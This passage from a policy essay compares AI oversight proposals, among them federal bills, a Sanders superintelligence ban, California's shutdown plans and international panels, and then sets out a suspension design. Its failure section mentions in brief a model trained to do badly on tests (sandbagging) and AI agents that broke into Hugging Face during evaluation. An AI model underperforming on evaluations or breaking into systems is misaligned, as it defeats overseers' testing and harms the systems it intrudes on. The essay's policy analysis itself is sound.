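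Even if its assessments had no consequences, the bill would stop developers from refusing access to testers, as they can with the British and American testing institutes. It also has a sensible rule for updating the compute threshold. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Elected politicians would keep control of the threshold, though they might take a long time to change it.

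### A ban on listed traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the most forceful of the American bills. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar, 2026) would also create a board of AI experts, but only to advise the department.

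A trigger lets a company release a model unless someone finds it dangerous, whereas a charter makes it wait until officials are satisfied. Disagreement among experts would therefore delay a release under a charter but not under a trigger. Tying the end of the pause to staffing would also let a president prolong it by leaving posts empty, as presidents left the Medicare payment board empty.

The Act would also permanently ban superintelligence, along with any system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits. The ban would apply automatically, without an expert panel having to make a finding first. Prosecutors and courts would decide whether a system had such a trait, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

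*Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the traits are too vague. A precursor is anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the first trait listed is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Sanders and Casar have said that today's models can automate research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already have. The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

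Supporters may not mind if the bill covers today's models, since they want to stop the companies now. These supporters include current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The bill's vagueness is harder to defend, because an engineer who could go to prison needs to know what is illegal. Fortune thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. Its drafters would have to define that term, which the September bill uses once without a definition.

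### California's shutdown power

California may act sooner than Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required a "kill switch" for dangerous models, but he revived the idea in September 2026 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). That month he also signed a law under which the state will certify independent organisations to review models and recommend ways to reduce their risks (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026).

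In November, California Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended going much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state set minimum standards and that independent testers check every model during training, development and deployment. Under the proposal, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of recursive self-improvement.

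How binding this would be depends on bills the legislature has not yet passed. If a failed check made a release unlawful, the testers' finding would take effect automatically, but if it only allowed an official to order a shutdown, the official could decline. The governor's summary refers to "authority" to act, which suggests the weaker version. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law", according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). On 1 December Newsom said he would issue another order within days so that state agencies could start preparing before any bill passed.

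### International panels

The main designs for an international panel are deliberately advisory. Pouget and colleagues, whose paper came from a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommend two separate reports because they think no single body can be both fast and acceptable to every government. The UN would produce a broad report every few years with governments closely involved, and independent scientists would write a yearly one on the risks of advanced AI. Involving governments makes them more likely to accept the findings, but it can also soften the findings. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of agreement. Governments would presumably push harder for soft wording if the findings bound them.

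Morse and colleagues, also at the Oxford initiative, designed a voting rule that limits this problem. A council of 40 governments would have to approve the yearly report, but the experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. A government that disagreed could add a footnote. They also suggested that a working group of experts propose thresholds for judging capabilities and risks. National legislatures could copy these thresholds into law and attach their own consequences, so an international panel could influence policy without any power of its own.

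Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged governments at a summit in Barbados to develop a framework to manage AI risks within a year and to back it with independent, credible oversight. Governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the next day he told the Security Council that the companies building AI must answer for it as the makers of aircraft and medicines do.

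Aviation shows how such oversight can be enforced. The UN's aviation agency sets safety standards but can't ground an aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet those standards, and if one fails, airlines from that country can't add new routes to the United States. An AI framework could work the same way if the governments of large markets were willing to enforce it, but the US government currently is not. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that in September President Trump had technology executives sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation.

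| Proposal | Who makes the finding | What the finding obliges someone to do | Degree of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary company commitments | The company | Nothing in law | None in law |
| SB 53 | The company | Whatever its own framework promises | Automatic, but on terms the company can rewrite |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | The Department of Energy | Nothing beyond reporting to the company and Congress | Publication only, with no duty to tell the public |
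| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prosecutors and courts | Stop developing, holding or using the system | Automatic |
| California's November recommendations | Independent testers and state officials | Not yet settled | Depends on the bills |
| Carnegie and Oxford panel designs | International experts | Nothing | Publication only |
| Guterres's framework | An independent overseer | Not yet settled | Depends on the negotiations |

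None of these proposals clearly uses the fourth degree of force, action by default unless politicians override it.

### What American law allows

Congress may make a law's effect depend on a fact that someone else determines. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that told the president to suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and other goods from any country whose own duties he found unreasonable. Congress had already decided what would follow, and had left him only "to determine some fact or state of things". If Congress leaves the executive more discretion, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. The test is lenient, and 1935 is the only year in which the Court has struck down laws for failing to guide the executive.

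Private experts need closer supervision. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company helps calculate the fees, partly because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision. If the federal government used independent testers like California's, a public official would probably need to make the final decision there too.

The Constitution limits who may hold federal power more strictly than how much power Congress may delegate. Anyone who exercises significant federal authority is an officer. The president must nominate senior officers, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let a department head appoint junior officers, but someone more senior must supervise them.

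The US Preventive Services Task Force is a panel of 16 volunteer experts whose assessments can be binding. It grades preventive services, such as cancer screening, and most private insurers must cover anything with an A or B grade at no charge to the patient. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement by six votes to three because the health secretary can dismiss the members at will and block a recommendation before it takes effect. Within weeks of the ruling, the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., postponed the task force's next meeting.

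An AI panel could have the same kind of power, also on the condition that a senior official can overrule it. Congress could avoid this condition by requiring the Senate to confirm each member, but confirmation takes time and a president may nominate nobody. Under *Bowsher v. Synar*, Congress could not put the panel under its own control instead.

The Constitution also limits how Congress can override a finding. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court held that one chamber can't cancel an executive decision by itself. Both chambers have to pass a measure and send it to the president. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president can keep a suspension in place with the support of just over a third of one chamber.

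### The Meroni doctrine

The equivalent European rule comes from a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal, and an Italian steelmaker called Meroni challenged the payments they demanded. The Court held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use a court could check against objective criteria, and not discretion wide enough to amount to making policy.

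The Court has since applied the doctrine less strictly. In 2014 it rejected a British challenge to the power of the EU's financial markets authority to restrict short selling (betting that a price will fall) when the practice threatens financial stability. The legislation set out when the authority could step in, and a restriction lapsed after three months unless the authority renewed it. The Court found these limits precise enough.

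A temporary suspension of an AI model could probably pass the same test if the law defined the threshold precisely. The EU's scientific panel can send a qualified alert about a "concrete identifiable risk", but that ground is probably too open-ended for the panel to impose a suspension by itself. It would be safer for the legislation to require the Commission to sign the order when the panel finds that a model meets the threshold.

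### A combined design

A legislature could put the better parts of these proposals together as follows.

1. The legislature writes the threshold, the kind of test and the consequence into law.
2. A developer has to submit each large model for testing before release. A written test lasting two weeks clears models that know too little to help anyone build a weapon.
3. If a model does well on the written test, its release waits for up to 60 days while researchers run a laboratory trial.
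4. A panel of experts votes on whether the result meets the threshold, and publishes its reasons. It doesn't vote on whether the company should release the model.
5. If the panel finds that the model meets the threshold, a named official has ten days to suspend the release for 90 days or publish reasons for refusing.
6. The legislature can lift the suspension early by a recorded vote. If it does nothing, the suspension stays in place.
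7. The panel can renew the suspension once, after a new test. A longer one needs a new law.

This design answers the complaint that experts have no mandate. If the legislature is divided, the model stays suspended for the first few months, just as political inaction let listed military bases close, but inaction can't make the suspension permanent. Letting the suspension lapse would be a poor rule for a model that anyone can download and nobody can recall, so the law could keep such a release on hold until the legislature votes.

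Under this design, the law could set a threshold for the invented model that might help someone build a biological weapon. The model would meet the threshold if untrained volunteers were at least twice as likely to complete a procedure with harmless bacteria when they had the model as when they had only the internet. In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each group, 30 succeed with the model and 12 without it, which is 2.5 times as many.

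The law must also specify how sure the panel has to be that a model meets this threshold. With so few volunteers, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 1.4 to 4.6, so the model may or may not double anyone's chances. The required level of certainty therefore changes the outcome. The table compares this model with a weaker one that helps only 15 volunteers succeed, for which the interval runs from 0.6 to 2.5.

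| Rule in the law | 30 succeed with the model | 15 succeed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend if the best estimate is at least 2 | Suspend | Release |
| Suspend only if the whole range is above 2 | Release | Release |
| Suspend unless the whole range is below 2 | Suspend | Suspend |

Under the second rule, a trial would need about 750 volunteers in each group to get the stronger model suspended, so a company would benefit from a small trial. Under the third, a small trial could get a nearly harmless model suspended, so the company would have a reason to pay for a bigger one. A legislature could reasonably use a cautious rule to decide which models need the laboratory trial, and the best estimate to decide which to suspend.

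Suppose the law uses the best estimate, the panel finds the model meets the threshold, and the official signs the order. The company strengthens the filters that block dangerous questions and asks for a new test with the filters on. This time 14 volunteers succeed, and the official lifts the suspension early. If the company had done nothing, the process could have delayed the model by almost six months, including the tests. Companies now replace their best models within months, so such a delay would be a heavy penalty, which is a reason to limit the trigger to a few very severe dangers.

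### Where the design could fail

A vague threshold, such as "substantial help" to weapon-makers, would undo much of the design by handing the value judgement back to the experts. But a precise threshold would cover only the dangers the legislature thought of. A model could score below a threshold for help with a bacterial procedure and still be very good at helping someone evade the checks that DNA suppliers make on their customers. The panel should be able to publish a warning about a danger like this, but under the design it could not suspend the model.

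Companies can also withhold evidence. The law could borrow the power to demand code and weights that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed, and treat a model as having met the threshold if its developer refuses. But testers can't demand a document they don't know about, and a developer could submit a version of the model that it had trained to do badly on the tests. Protecting employees who report such concealment would help.

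Some models could cause harm before the design applied to them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under evaluation, so a rule about releases would not have stopped them. California's plan to check models during training covers this gap better.

False alarms could lead an official to refuse orders routinely. In the United States the courts would probably insist that a senior official have the power to refuse, so the law can only make refusals public and require reasons for them. A recorded vote makes members of the legislature answer for lifting a suspension, but it won't deter them if voters also think the alarms are false. Congress also can't reliably force itself to vote, since either chamber can change its own rules, as the House did with the Medicare warnings. The design therefore keeps the suspension in force unless Congress votes to lift it.

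Repeal is the hardest failure to design against, because no legislature can stop a later one from changing the law. A short suspension may provoke less opposition than a ban, since a company that can fix its model in a few weeks has less reason to spend money fighting the law. An expiry date like the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let opponents end the law just by blocking its renewal. A better design would schedule votes on updating the threshold and keep the old threshold in force if a vote fails. The risk of repeal would probably be highest after the first serious false alarm, when the law had cost one company a great deal and nobody could point to a disaster it had prevented.
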